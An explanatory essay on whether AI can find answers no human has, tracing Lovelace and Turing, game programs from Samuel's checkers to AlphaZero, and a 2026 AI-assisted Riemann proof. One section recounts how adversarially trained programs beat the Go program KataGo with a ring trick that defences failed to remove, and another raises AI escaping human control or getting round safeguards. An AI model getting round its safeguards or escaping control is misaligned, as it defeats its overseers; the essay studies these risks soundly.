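# Whether AI can solve problems humans have not solved, and how to weigh optimism about AI against warnings of doom

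## What the question asks

In November 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, passed a series of independent computer checks. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found the proof with the company's artificial intelligence (AI) model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities announced the result of the checks in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People had argued since the nineteenth century about whether a machine could do such a thing. They disagree about whether AI can find answers that no human has found or only reproduces human work and speeds it up, and about how the answer affects the case for and against fearing AI.

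### Four things "solve" can mean

People who disagree about whether AI can solve what humans have not solved often have different achievements in mind.

In the plainest sense, solving a problem humans have not solved means finding an answer nobody had. A plumber who traces a leak that three others gave up on has done this, even if she used the same tools and methods. In mathematics and science, the usual test is an open problem, meaning a well-posed question to which no human has published an answer.

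Solving a problem by a new method is a different achievement from solving one that nobody has solved, because the answer may already be known. For example, most people peel garlic with a knife. The first person to shake the cloves in a closed jar until the skins came off found a new method, but the result was the same peeled garlic.

Other answers would take any human too long to find. Suppose the police have one fingerprint and ten million cards to compare it with. A clerk who compares one card a minute, forty hours a week, needs about eighty years. The clerk can do each comparison, but there are too many of them. Computers have done this kind of work for so long that it impresses few people now, but a cure that would take eighty years of clerical work to find is as far out of reach as one that needs a genius.

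Finally, someone has to choose a problem worth solving. A nurse who notices that patients on her ward fall mostly between three and four in the morning, and asks why, may have done the most useful part of the work even though she hasn't solved the problem yet.

One result can count as a success in some of these ways and not in others. Alpöge told an interviewer after he graduated in 2014 that his dream was to solve the Riemann hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. So a human chose the problem, however much of the answer came from Claude. People can also dispute whether an answer has been found. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that people should be able to share and understand a proof and gain insight from it. By that standard, an argument that only computers have followed is not yet a proof.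 Their objection concerns what counts as a proof and what mathematicians should want from one, so someone could agree with them and still believe the hypothesis is true because of the computer checks.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The classic objection to machine originality dates from 1843, when the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a machine that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. According to the University of Oklahoma's description of the notes, it would have been a programmable computer that read instructions from punched cards and could repeat steps or choose between them. Lovelace wanted to guard against exaggerated ideas of its powers. The engine, she wrote, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything." It could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. In the longer text reproduced in Libarynth's *the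 analytical engine*, she adds that the engine can follow an analysis but cannot anticipate any truth, and that its role is to help us use what we already know.

Lovelace thought the engine could produce answers that nobody had, including some that people could hardly reach by hand. In an earlier note she pointed out that it could solve a formula that nobody had ever worked out, as long as somebody knew the series of operations. Her example was the motion of the moon. Astronomers had calculated about 295 of the relevant coefficients, but their figures agreed exactly for only 101 of them. She thought the engine would get rid of the errors of computation. But she denied that it could find a new method, which would mean seeing a relation that no one had told it to look for.

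Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, took up the objection in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950). He conceded that Lovelace had seen no evidence that a machine could think for itself. But the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital machine. If any digital machine could originate something, a suitably programmed Analytical Engine could too.

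Turing answered the complaint that a machine can never take us by surprise by saying that machines surprised him all the time, because he did his calculations in a hurry, got them wrong, and forgot what he had assumed. He also described a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another one, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next. Anthropic's own account of its research describes a more recent case. In a failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude produced a different result that nobody had asked for, and two mathematicians on Anthropic's staff then examined it.

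Surprise is weak evidence of originality, since dice surprise people too. Turing expected a critic to say that the creative act lay in the person who felt the surprise, and he answered that this would be equally true if the surprise came from a book or another person. That is fair, but it leaves open whether the machine did anything creative. Turing made a better point when he said that philosophers and mathematicians are prone to assume, wrongly, that whoever knows a fact knows at once everything that follows from it. Anyone who assumes this will see no merit in working out consequences. But every theorem is a consequence of axioms that mathematicians already accept, so the same assumption would imply that no mathematician has ever found anything new.

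Turing also replied to the complaint that machines never do anything really new. He asked who can be certain that his own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching, or come from following well-known general principles. This does not show that machines originate anything, but anyone who discounts a machine's result because it came from training has to explain why a human result that came from an education should count.

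### Three kinds of creativity

Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist who studied creativity in people and computers, distinguished three kinds of originality in *The Creative Mind* (second edition 2004). Lovelace and Turing had both written as if there were only one kind.

Combining puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists pictured the atom as a tiny solar system. Exploring means finding something that an accepted set of rules allows but nobody had noticed, such as a strong new move in an old chess opening. Transforming changes one of the rules, so that ideas that made no sense before become possible. Arnold Schoenberg did this when he stopped writing music in a home key, and so did the geometers who dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines.

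In Boden's terms, a machine that explores an existing set of rules thoroughly may produce answers nobody had without changing how anyone thinks. Hard problems in mathematics attract attention partly because people expect them to need more than exploration. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, said in March 2026 that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that had seemed unrelated, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Those are close to what Boden calls transforming and combining. Mathematicians have yet to work out whether the proof that now exists contains either.

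### Language models, reinforcement learning, checkers and formal proof

Claude is a language model, which is a neural network trained to predict text and usually trained further to reason and use tools. A neural network is a very long calculation, often with many billions of adjustable numbers. Developers cut a huge body of writing into short pieces, feed the network a passage, and have it give a probability to every piece that might come next. The usual measure of its error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that did come next. If the passage is "the capital of France is" and the next piece is "Paris", the error is about 1.6 (in natural logarithms) when the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2, and about 0.1 when it gives 0.9. A training program then adjusts all the numbers slightly to lower the error, and repeats this across the whole body of writing. The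 model writes by picking a piece according to its probabilities, adding it to the passage, and repeating the process.

That procedure favours whatever people would probably have written, whether or not it is true. This is the main reason to suspect that a language model can only reproduce work that people have already done.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, each attempt earns a score, and training adjusts the system towards whatever earned a higher one. Turing outlined this idea when he proposed a "child machine" in which events shortly before a punishment would become less likely to recur, and events shortly before a reward more likely. He built one and taught it a few things, but said his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also noted that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information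 that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of them. Each one is a yes or no, which carries at most one bit. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing each word, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. This limit helps explain why developers often start with a model that has already learned from text and use reinforcement learning afterwards.

The most dependable source for the score is a checker, any procedure for telling right answers from wrong ones. A game's rules, a test suite for software and a laboratory experiment are all checkers. Checking an answer is often far easier than finding one. Someone who looks for the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051 by trying the primes in order will fail twenty-two times before reaching 83, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Checkers vary a great deal in quality. The rules of chess settle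 at once whether a position is checkmate, while a faulty program can pass every test written for it, and an experiment may take months and still mislead. Nobody has a checker for a question such as whether a tax is fair.

A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step, which is about the strictest checking there is. Mathematicians normally leave out steps that a trained reader can supply, but a proof in Lean must account for them. Google DeepMind's system AlphaProof combines formal proof with reinforcement learning. The Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo, in *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025), explains that Google DeepMind translated about 80 million mathematical statements into Lean's form and trained the system on them by reinforcement learning. When AlphaProof meets a hard problem, it also generates millions of similar ones and practises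 on those. This process is slow. Om Sang-il, a mathematician at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, told the paper that AlphaProof has to prove from scratch any theorem missing from Lean's library of proofs, where a human would simply cite it.

A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks proofs by testing whether each step follows from basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives two reasons why having one computer check another's work is less circular than it sounds. The kernel is an older, entirely literal kind of program that does none of a language model's statistical guessing. Programmers have also written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

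A proof can pass a check in Lean without proving the intended theorem. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, put to anyone who claims to have a proof in Lean. Does the formal statement mean the same as the informal one? Does Lean accept the code without errors? Does the code prove the theorem as stated? Does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel? Software can do most of the checking for the last three, but the first needs a person who knows the mathematics, because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Torres also notes that confirming a proof is valid does not explain it.

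### Why hope and fear belong together

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told *Scientific American* that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis "is not one I'd want to meet." When the proof arrived, he compiled the code himself and called it a human triumph and a day for celebration. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reprints both remarks.

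Optimism about AI and warnings of doom are easier to reconcile than they look. Someone who hopes that AI will cure Alzheimer's disease and someone who fears that it will escape human control usually both assume that it will find things people cannot. A system that could think of a treatment no biologist had considered might also think of a way round a safeguard that its engineers considered sound. A sceptic who rejects this assumption can therefore dismiss both hopes and fears like these. But AI could also help or harm people without finding anything new. Faster routine laboratory work could save lives, and a machine that only copied known attacks could do serious harm.

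Success in one field also doesn't show that an AI will succeed in another. "Superhuman" only means better than the best humans at a stated task. Understanding AI treats it as a serious possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. A model could then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Expectations about AI fall roughly into four camps. One expects great benefit. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist with money in AI companies, predicted in "Why AI Will Save the World" (2023) that AI would improve almost everything people care about, and he called the idea that it would decide to kill humanity a category error.

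Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known author of doom warnings. These are claims that advanced AI has a substantial chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. He likened the Riemann announcement to a private company reporting that it had produced a million tons of enriched uranium. He accepts that such AI could cure diseases but doubts that anyone would be alive to benefit.

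Dario Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) suggested that AI might fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten. He has also warned repeatedly that the technology could end in disaster. He runs Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in being believed about what AI can do.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, expects AI to bring neither abundance nor extinction. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna treated the promises of one and the warnings of the other as two forms of the same hype, since both depend on AI having powers that she thinks it lacks. She is concerned about the harms people already suffer from AI, such as worse working conditions and automated decisions that treat them unfairly.

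## How game programs came to play better than people

Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Games were an early test of this idea because their results show clearly who plays better. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers (draughts) program that learned to play better than he could.

### Samuel's checkers program

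The program looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions it reached, and chose the move that led to the best score, assuming the opponent would always pick the reply worst for the program. Each score was a weighted sum of measurements, such as how many pieces each side had and how freely each side could move.

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel explained how the program adjusted the weights. It compared the score it had first given a position with the score it got by the slower method of looking several moves further on. If the second score was higher, the program treated the first as too low and gave more weight to the terms that had counted in the position's favour.

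Samuel also had the program play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept its weights fixed for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost too often, usually three times, the program changed Alpha's weights drastically to get it unstuck.

Samuel reported that his checkers program learned to play better than he did in eight or ten hours of play, but he had given it a good deal of help. It chose its terms from a list of 38 that he had written, and he admitted that nobody had found a satisfactory way for a program to invent its own. He also had to tell it that having more pieces was good. If he had told it the opposite, it would have learned to give its pieces away more and more skilfully. Eight years later, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel reported that a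 much improved version still couldn't outplay the masters.

### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by 3½ games to 2½ in 1997. It won mainly by examining more positions than anyone had before, about 200 million a second on average, using 480 chips that IBM had designed for chess. People supplied most of the judgement. The engineers took the criteria for scoring positions from chess books, and a database summarised what grandmasters had played in several million opening positions.

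Programs of this kind use a method called alpha-beta search, which saves an enormous amount of work and never changes the answer. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level, then sees that a different move would let the opponent win the program's queen. It can reject the second move without checking whether another reply would be even worse.

Deep Blue most resembles the clerk with ten million fingerprint cards, because a grandmaster could have followed any single step of its calculation, but no person could have done them all.

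The same recipe failed in Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves and a game lasts about 80 moves, which gives roughly 10¹²³ possible sequences of moves. A Go position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, which gives roughly 10³⁵⁹ sequences. The harder obstacle was that nobody could write down what makes a Go position good. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the game is so subtle that no scientist found rules of thumb that worked, so programs had to learn the knowledge instead.

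### AlphaGo and move 37

AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, began by imitating people. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a neural network on 30 million positions from games on an online Go server until it could predict the human player's move 57% of the time. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training adjusted it towards moves that led to wins. The copy eventually beat the original in more than 80% of games. Another network learned to predict the winner from a position. The team trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, because when they had used complete human games, it had memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions.

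During a match, AlphaGo used these networks to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate the resulting positions. The search worked better with the network that imitated people than with the stronger copy. The team guessed that this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves, while the copy had learned to focus on a single best one.

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. In the second game, AlphaGo played move 37 diagonally above one of Lee's stones, on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals thought such a move gave away too much territory. The AlphaGo team put the chance of a human player choosing the move at 1 in 10,000, according to its account reproduced by History of Information. Fan Hui, who had advised the team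 after his defeat, said in remarks published by Google Arts & Culture that no experienced human player would ever have played it. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but the move changed his mind. Google DeepMind quotes him as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

The 1 in 10,000 figure comes from AlphaGo's own estimate of human play, not from a count of how often people had played the move. A move can also be surprising without being original, just as a roll of the dice can. People were impressed because the move was both unexpected and good. The same account gives the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win, so by this measure Lee was as original as the program.

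Bailey argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that AlphaGo must have learned the value of a move like Move 37 during self-play, and that another training run on the same human games might never have tried one. So AlphaGo could start from human games and still find a good move that human players would almost certainly have passed over. In Boden's terms this was exploring, because the rules and aim of the game did not change.

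### The self-play loop in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program trained without any human games. It started from random play and learned only by playing against itself, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. DeepMind then used nearly the same method for AlphaZero, which learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

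The loop starts with one neural network. Given a position, it outputs a probability for each legal move and a number, called the value, that estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is. In AlphaZero, a value of +1 means a certain win, 0 a draw and −1 a certain loss. At first these numbers are meaningless because the network's settings are random.

Before each move, the program runs a search of several hundred simulations (800 for AlphaZero, 1,600 for AlphaGo Zero). Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search hasn't examined yet. The network gives that position a value, and the search adds the value to the average for every move along the line. At each step of the line, the search picks the move *a* with the highest

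*Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*))

Here *Q*(*a*) is the average value the search has found so far after move *a*, *P*(*a*) is the probability the network gave that move, *n*(*a*) is the number of times the search has tried it, and *N* is the total number of tries across all moves from that position. The constant *c* sets how much the search explores. The part after the plus sign is a bonus for moves that the network favours but the search has tried little, and it shrinks as the search tries them more.

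Suppose a position has three legal moves, the search has made 16 tries, and *c* is 1. The square root of 16 is 4.

| Move | Network's probability *P* | Tries *n* | Average value *Q* | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 11 | 0.20 | 0.6 × 4 / 12 = 0.20 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.3 × 4 / 5 = 0.24 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.1 × 4 / 2 = 0.20 | 0.50 |

The next simulation tries C, although the network rated it the least likely move. If that simulation returns a value of +0.50, C's average rises to 0.40, its total becomes about 0.54, and the search tries it again. If it returns −0.50, C's average falls to −0.10, its total drops to about 0.04, and the search goes back to A.

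Suppose C keeps doing well, and after 800 simulations the search has tried A 200 times, B 40 times and C 560 times. The shares are 0.25, 0.05 and 0.70. In training games, AlphaZero picks its move at random according to these shares, so that the games reach a variety of positions. In matches, it plays the move it tried most often.

When the game ends, the rules settle who won, and training adjusts the network to reduce

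(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*

plus a small penalty for large settings in the network. In this formula *v* is the value the network gave the position, *z* is the actual result (+1, 0 or −1), *p* is the network's probability for each move, and *π* is that move's share of the tries. The second part resembles the error measure for a language model, except that the target is the search's shares instead of the next piece of a human's text. In the example it comes to about 1.80 with the network's original probabilities, and would fall to about 0.75 if the network learned to match the shares exactly. If the network had given the position a value of 0.1 and the player went on to win, the first part would be 0.9², or 0.81.

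The next game uses the improved network, so its search starts from better guesses and usually finds even better moves. This is Samuel's idea of correcting quick judgements by looking ahead, but the network also learns for itself what to look for in a position, which Samuel's program couldn't do.

A program can improve by learning from its own guesses because the rules decide the result of each finished game, whatever the network predicted. Early in training, the network can learn to recognise positions that are nearly won or lost. A search that starts a few moves earlier and reaches those positions then gets useful values, and training on them improves the network's evaluation of the earlier positions too.

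AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After three hours it captured stones greedily, as a beginner does, and by 19 hours it had learned the basics of attack, defence and territory. It found corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred variations that had been unknown. It was slow to learn ladders, capturing sequences that people learn in their first lessons. After 72 hours it played the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee, under the conditions of that match, and won all 100 games.

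For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but it played worse, and AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day. In Go, then, imitating experts well and playing well had turned out to be different skills. (The next section describes a chess model that nevertheless outplayed the people it learned from.)

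Searching ahead still mattered a great deal after training. A longer training run of 40 days produced a program with an Elo rating of 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The program rated only 3,055 when it played the move its network gave the highest probability, without searching.

### How far people have checked AlphaZero's results

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the first AlphaZero paper, reported that AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs, without a loss. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected that giving both programs one minute for every move wasted Stockfish's ability to decide when to spend more time on a move.

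The later paper addressed much of this. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported a 1,000-game chess match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, with three hours per side plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong library of openings. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 60 million, so its advantage didn't come from examining more positions.

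DeepMind ran all these matches itself and never released the program. Better evidence that the published method worked came from volunteers, who used it to build an open-source program, Leela Chess Zero. In 2019, Leela beat Stockfish in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, a public competition.

The claim that AlphaZero learned with no human knowledge except the rules is close to true. DeepMind also matched the network's design to the grid of the board, used the typical number of legal moves to set how much the program experimented, and counted very long games of chess and shogi as draws. None of this is knowledge of how to play well. The program had no human teacher, but its training needed more than 5,000 specialised processors.

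### What human players learned

Professional Go players improved after AlphaGo. Shin and his colleagues (2023) examined seven decades of professional games, more than 5.8 million moves according to CityU's *Unleashing Human Potential How Superhuman AI Influences Decision Making*. For each move, they used a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program rated highest, and a small gap between the two meant a good decision. They counted a move as novel if it produced a sequence that had not appeared in earlier games.

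Scientific American reports that the quality of human Go players' decisions stayed roughly level for 66 years, then began to climb after AlphaGo's matches of 2016 and 2017. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. Novel moves had on average been worse than familiar ones before AlphaGo, but afterwards they became associated with better decisions.

Copying the program's moves would raise players' scores automatically, because a program also marked the moves. To check whether players had simply memorised them, the researchers looked separately at moves that differed from the program's choice, and found more novelty there too. That makes pure copying unlikely, although a player could still reach an original move through a memorised opening. The study can't rule out other causes, because every professional experienced the same change at the same time, and the researchers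 write that AI "may have improved" human decisions.

How people use the programs probably matters. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier study of Go, found that players seemed to improve when they could observe the AI's reasoning. A professional can now see what a program predicts will happen after each reply, which is more useful than a record of the moves it played.

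Chess gives a more direct test of whether people can understand what a program has found. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in PNAS in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for patterns that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that a weaker version of the network could learn from examples and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. They then found chess positions that showed each pattern clearly.

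Four leading grandmasters tried to find the best moves in some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's answers, and then tried new positions of the same kinds. All four did better on the new positions. With only four players and no comparison group, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the new ideas and how much from practice with unusual puzzles. Still, the result is some evidence that AlphaZero had found chess ideas that people didn't have but could learn.

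### A superhuman program with a blind spot

KataGo is an open-source Go program that builds on AlphaGo Zero's methods and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat it. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, although amateurs could easily beat them.

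They won by luring KataGo into a particular mistake. The attacker lets KataGo surround a group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones from outside. KataGo keeps treating the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. A decent human player would see the danger. The trick also worked on other superhuman Go programs that the attackers had never trained against. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play, the Financial Times reported in February 2023.

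KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training, but the weakness remained. Tseng and colleagues then tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They trained on hand-built positions showing the attack, trained through repeated rounds against new attackers, and replaced the network with one of a different design. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none held against newly trained attackers. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were again variations on the ring.

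The self-play loop helps explain this. Training improves the network on the positions that come up when the program plays itself, and two strong players rarely build a ring of that kind. A rating measures a program's average performance against its usual opponents, while an attacker needs only one type of position that the program misjudges. KataGo is superhuman at ordinary Go but plays worse than a club player in certain positions. This weakness has been hard to remove even though Go has simple rules and anyone can generate as many examples as they like, which is a bad sign for other systems.

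### Human and machine teams

After Kasparov lost to Deep Blue, he promoted a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. In "The Chess Master and the Computer" (2010), he described a 1998 match of this kind against Veselin Topalov, which ended 3–3. A month earlier, he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. He concluded that the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

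Kasparov's main evidence for teaming people with computers was a 2005 online chess tournament open to any mixture of the two. Some grandmasters entered with several machines each. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three ordinary computers and were good at deciding what to have them examine. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good way of working could beat both a strong computer alone and a grandmaster with a machine but a worse way of working.

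That was a reasonable conclusion in 2005, when the programs still made strategic mistakes that a good player could spot. The programs have improved enormously since. Suppose a program is right in 95 of every 100 disagreements with a grandmaster. If the grandmaster can't tell which five are the exceptions, he or she does best by never overruling the program, and then the team plays exactly as well as the program alone.

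In correspondence chess, players may take days over a move, and the main international federation lets them use programs. Players can still choose the opening and decide which lines deserve a long analysis. But nearly all games at the top level end in draws, so it is hard to tell whether these choices help. At normal speeds, a human partner most likely adds nothing to a top chess program. Go may be an exception, because a person who knows about the ring attack could spot a danger that KataGo fails to detect.

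### What games have that most problems lack

Samuel chose checkers partly because its rules are definite and known, and he noted that many economically important problems lack such rules. AlphaZero depended even more heavily on known rules. Its search looks at positions that would follow from moves it hasn't made, and the rules of chess determine exactly what those positions are, whereas nobody can predict so exactly what a new tax will do to an economy.

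Games also end in a result that nobody can dispute. A program rewarded for winning at chess can't earn the reward by looking as though it has won. With most other goals, somebody has to choose a measure, and a system can raise its score without achieving the goal.

Game programs can also practice far more than people can. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in about nine hours. A person who finished a game every hour, day and night, would need about 5,000 years to play that many. Losing a game wastes only a little electricity, and a program that plays itself always has an opponent about as strong as it is. Silver and colleagues said their approach applied most directly to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both sides can see the whole position.

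Some problems outside games have some of these features. A formal proof follows fixed rules and its result is certain, but a mathematician has no opponent who improves at the same pace. Medicine has much less in common with games, because a doctor can't treat the same patient in 800 different ways, see how each one turns out, and then go back and choose.

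## Whether a model trained on human work can do better than the humans

A language model starts by learning to predict what people wrote, unlike AlphaZero, which learned chess without studying any human games. Many people conclude that a language model can't do better work than the people it learned from.

### The ceiling argument

If training worked perfectly, the model's probabilities would exactly match what people would write next. Text sampled from the model would then be as good as human text, with the same mistakes at the same rate. If the model gave some probability to an answer better than any person would give, its prediction error would rise, because nobody wrote that answer. More text and computing power would bring the model closer to human level but not beyond it.

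Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave this kind of scepticism its best-known phrase in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021). They described a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language according to how often they occur together, without reference to meaning. They were writing about meaning and harms such as bias, and didn't claim a limit on how skilled a model could become. But if a model only recombines phrases, it is hard to see how it could outdo the people who wrote them.

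Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, objects instead that a language model's mistakes can build up because it writes one piece at a time. If each piece has a chance *e* of sending the answer wrong, an answer of *n* pieces stays right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With a 1% chance of error per piece, that is about 37% after 100 pieces and less than 1% after 500. But the formula assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake, and current models often detect one partway through and start again. LeCun separately argues that text contains too little about the physical world to teach a system how the world works.

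In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky replied to the ceiling argument by pointing out that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Somewhere on the internet there is probably a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes. Whoever wrote it only had to multiply the primes, but a model reading from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it, which is much harder. Similarly, scientists reporting an experiment only had to write down how it came out, while a perfect predictor would have to work out the result in advance.

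So the prediction task leaves room to improve beyond human ability. A real model may not get as far as the task allows, and Yudkowsky didn't expect one to factor large numbers. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a related argument, that a human brain also predicts what it will sense next. Few people would take that as a limit on what humans can think.

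A model can predict human work well without doing better work itself. A model that could predict both beginners and grandmasters would play like a beginner when continuing a beginner's game. To get more than typical human work out of it, someone has to use it differently.

### How averaging removes mistakes

If three judges each decide 60% of cases correctly and their mistakes are independent, all three are right in 0.6³ = 21.6% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%. A majority vote is therefore right in 64.8% of cases, more than any single judge. Eleven such judges would reach about 75%, and 101 would reach about 98%.

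The gain disappears if the judges all make the same mistakes. If all three learned the law from one faulty textbook and always follow it, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as each judge alone. If they follow the textbook in half the cases and judge independently in the rest, the majority is right 62.4% of the time, and adding judges can never raise that above 80%. On questions that most people get wrong, a majority vote is less accurate than a single judge. If independent judges are each right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

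Choosing a language model's most probable output can work something like taking a vote among the people whose work it was trained on. Suppose 40% of players find the right move in a chess position, and the rest are spread evenly over ten different blunders, at 6% each. A model that copies these proportions blunders 60% of the time, but if it always plays its most probable move, it gets the position right every time.

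Developers control this with a setting called the temperature, τ. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, nothing changes. At 0.5, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and at 0.1 the largest rises above 0.99.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried this with chess. They trained small language models on written records of games from the website Lichess. They limited one model's training to games by players rated up to 1000, another's to 1300 and a third's to 1500. The training data included the moves and results but not the players' ratings or the rules. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five tries lost the game.

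At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They outplayed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't outplay them at all. The comparison with people is indirect because the ratings come from 300 games per model against weak settings of Stockfish, which the researchers had rated against programs that imitate human players.

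Lowering the temperature raised the model's chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. One would expect this if weak players play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment, and different players make different blunders.

It would also explain why the 1500 model failed. Zhang and colleagues measured how varied people's moves were in common positions, and found less variety each time they raised the rating limit. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a 1500 player who makes random slips, but that a 1500 player doesn't differ from a 2000 player in the same way. If 1500 players tend to make the same mistakes, averaging their moves won't correct them.

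The researchers also proved when a model can beat its teachers in this way. In their simplest setting, every training example comes from one of *k* experts picked at random, and the model learns the mixture perfectly. If *R*₁ to *R*ₖ are the experts' average scores, the model's score at a temperature of 1 is

(*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₖ) / *k*

The ceiling argument is correct for a model that copies people in the proportions it saw, because its expected score is the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's. At low enough temperatures, however, the model beats the best expert if and only if the most probable answers in the combined distribution of people's answers do.

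A model trained on human work can do better than the humans when they are good at different things. Suppose one chess player always finds the right move in openings, another always does in endgames, and each otherwise picks at random from ten moves, one of which is right. On a test with equal numbers of openings and endgames, each player gets 55% right. A model that learns an equal mixture of the two players gives the right move a probability of 0.55 in every position and each wrong move 0.05, so if it always picks the most probable move, it gets every position right.

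Zhang and colleagues cautioned that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't. A rating of 1500 is ordinary for an amateur, and averaging can only pick out answers that many people already give. Averaging makes a model more reliable than the people it learned from, which is useful, but Lovelace could have accepted that without changing her mind about originality.

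### Joining what different people know

A model can also outdo any one person by drawing on what different people know. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied this using a world of made-up names and facts, so that the model couldn't already have learned them. The researchers trained a language model on what simulated experts wrote about this world.

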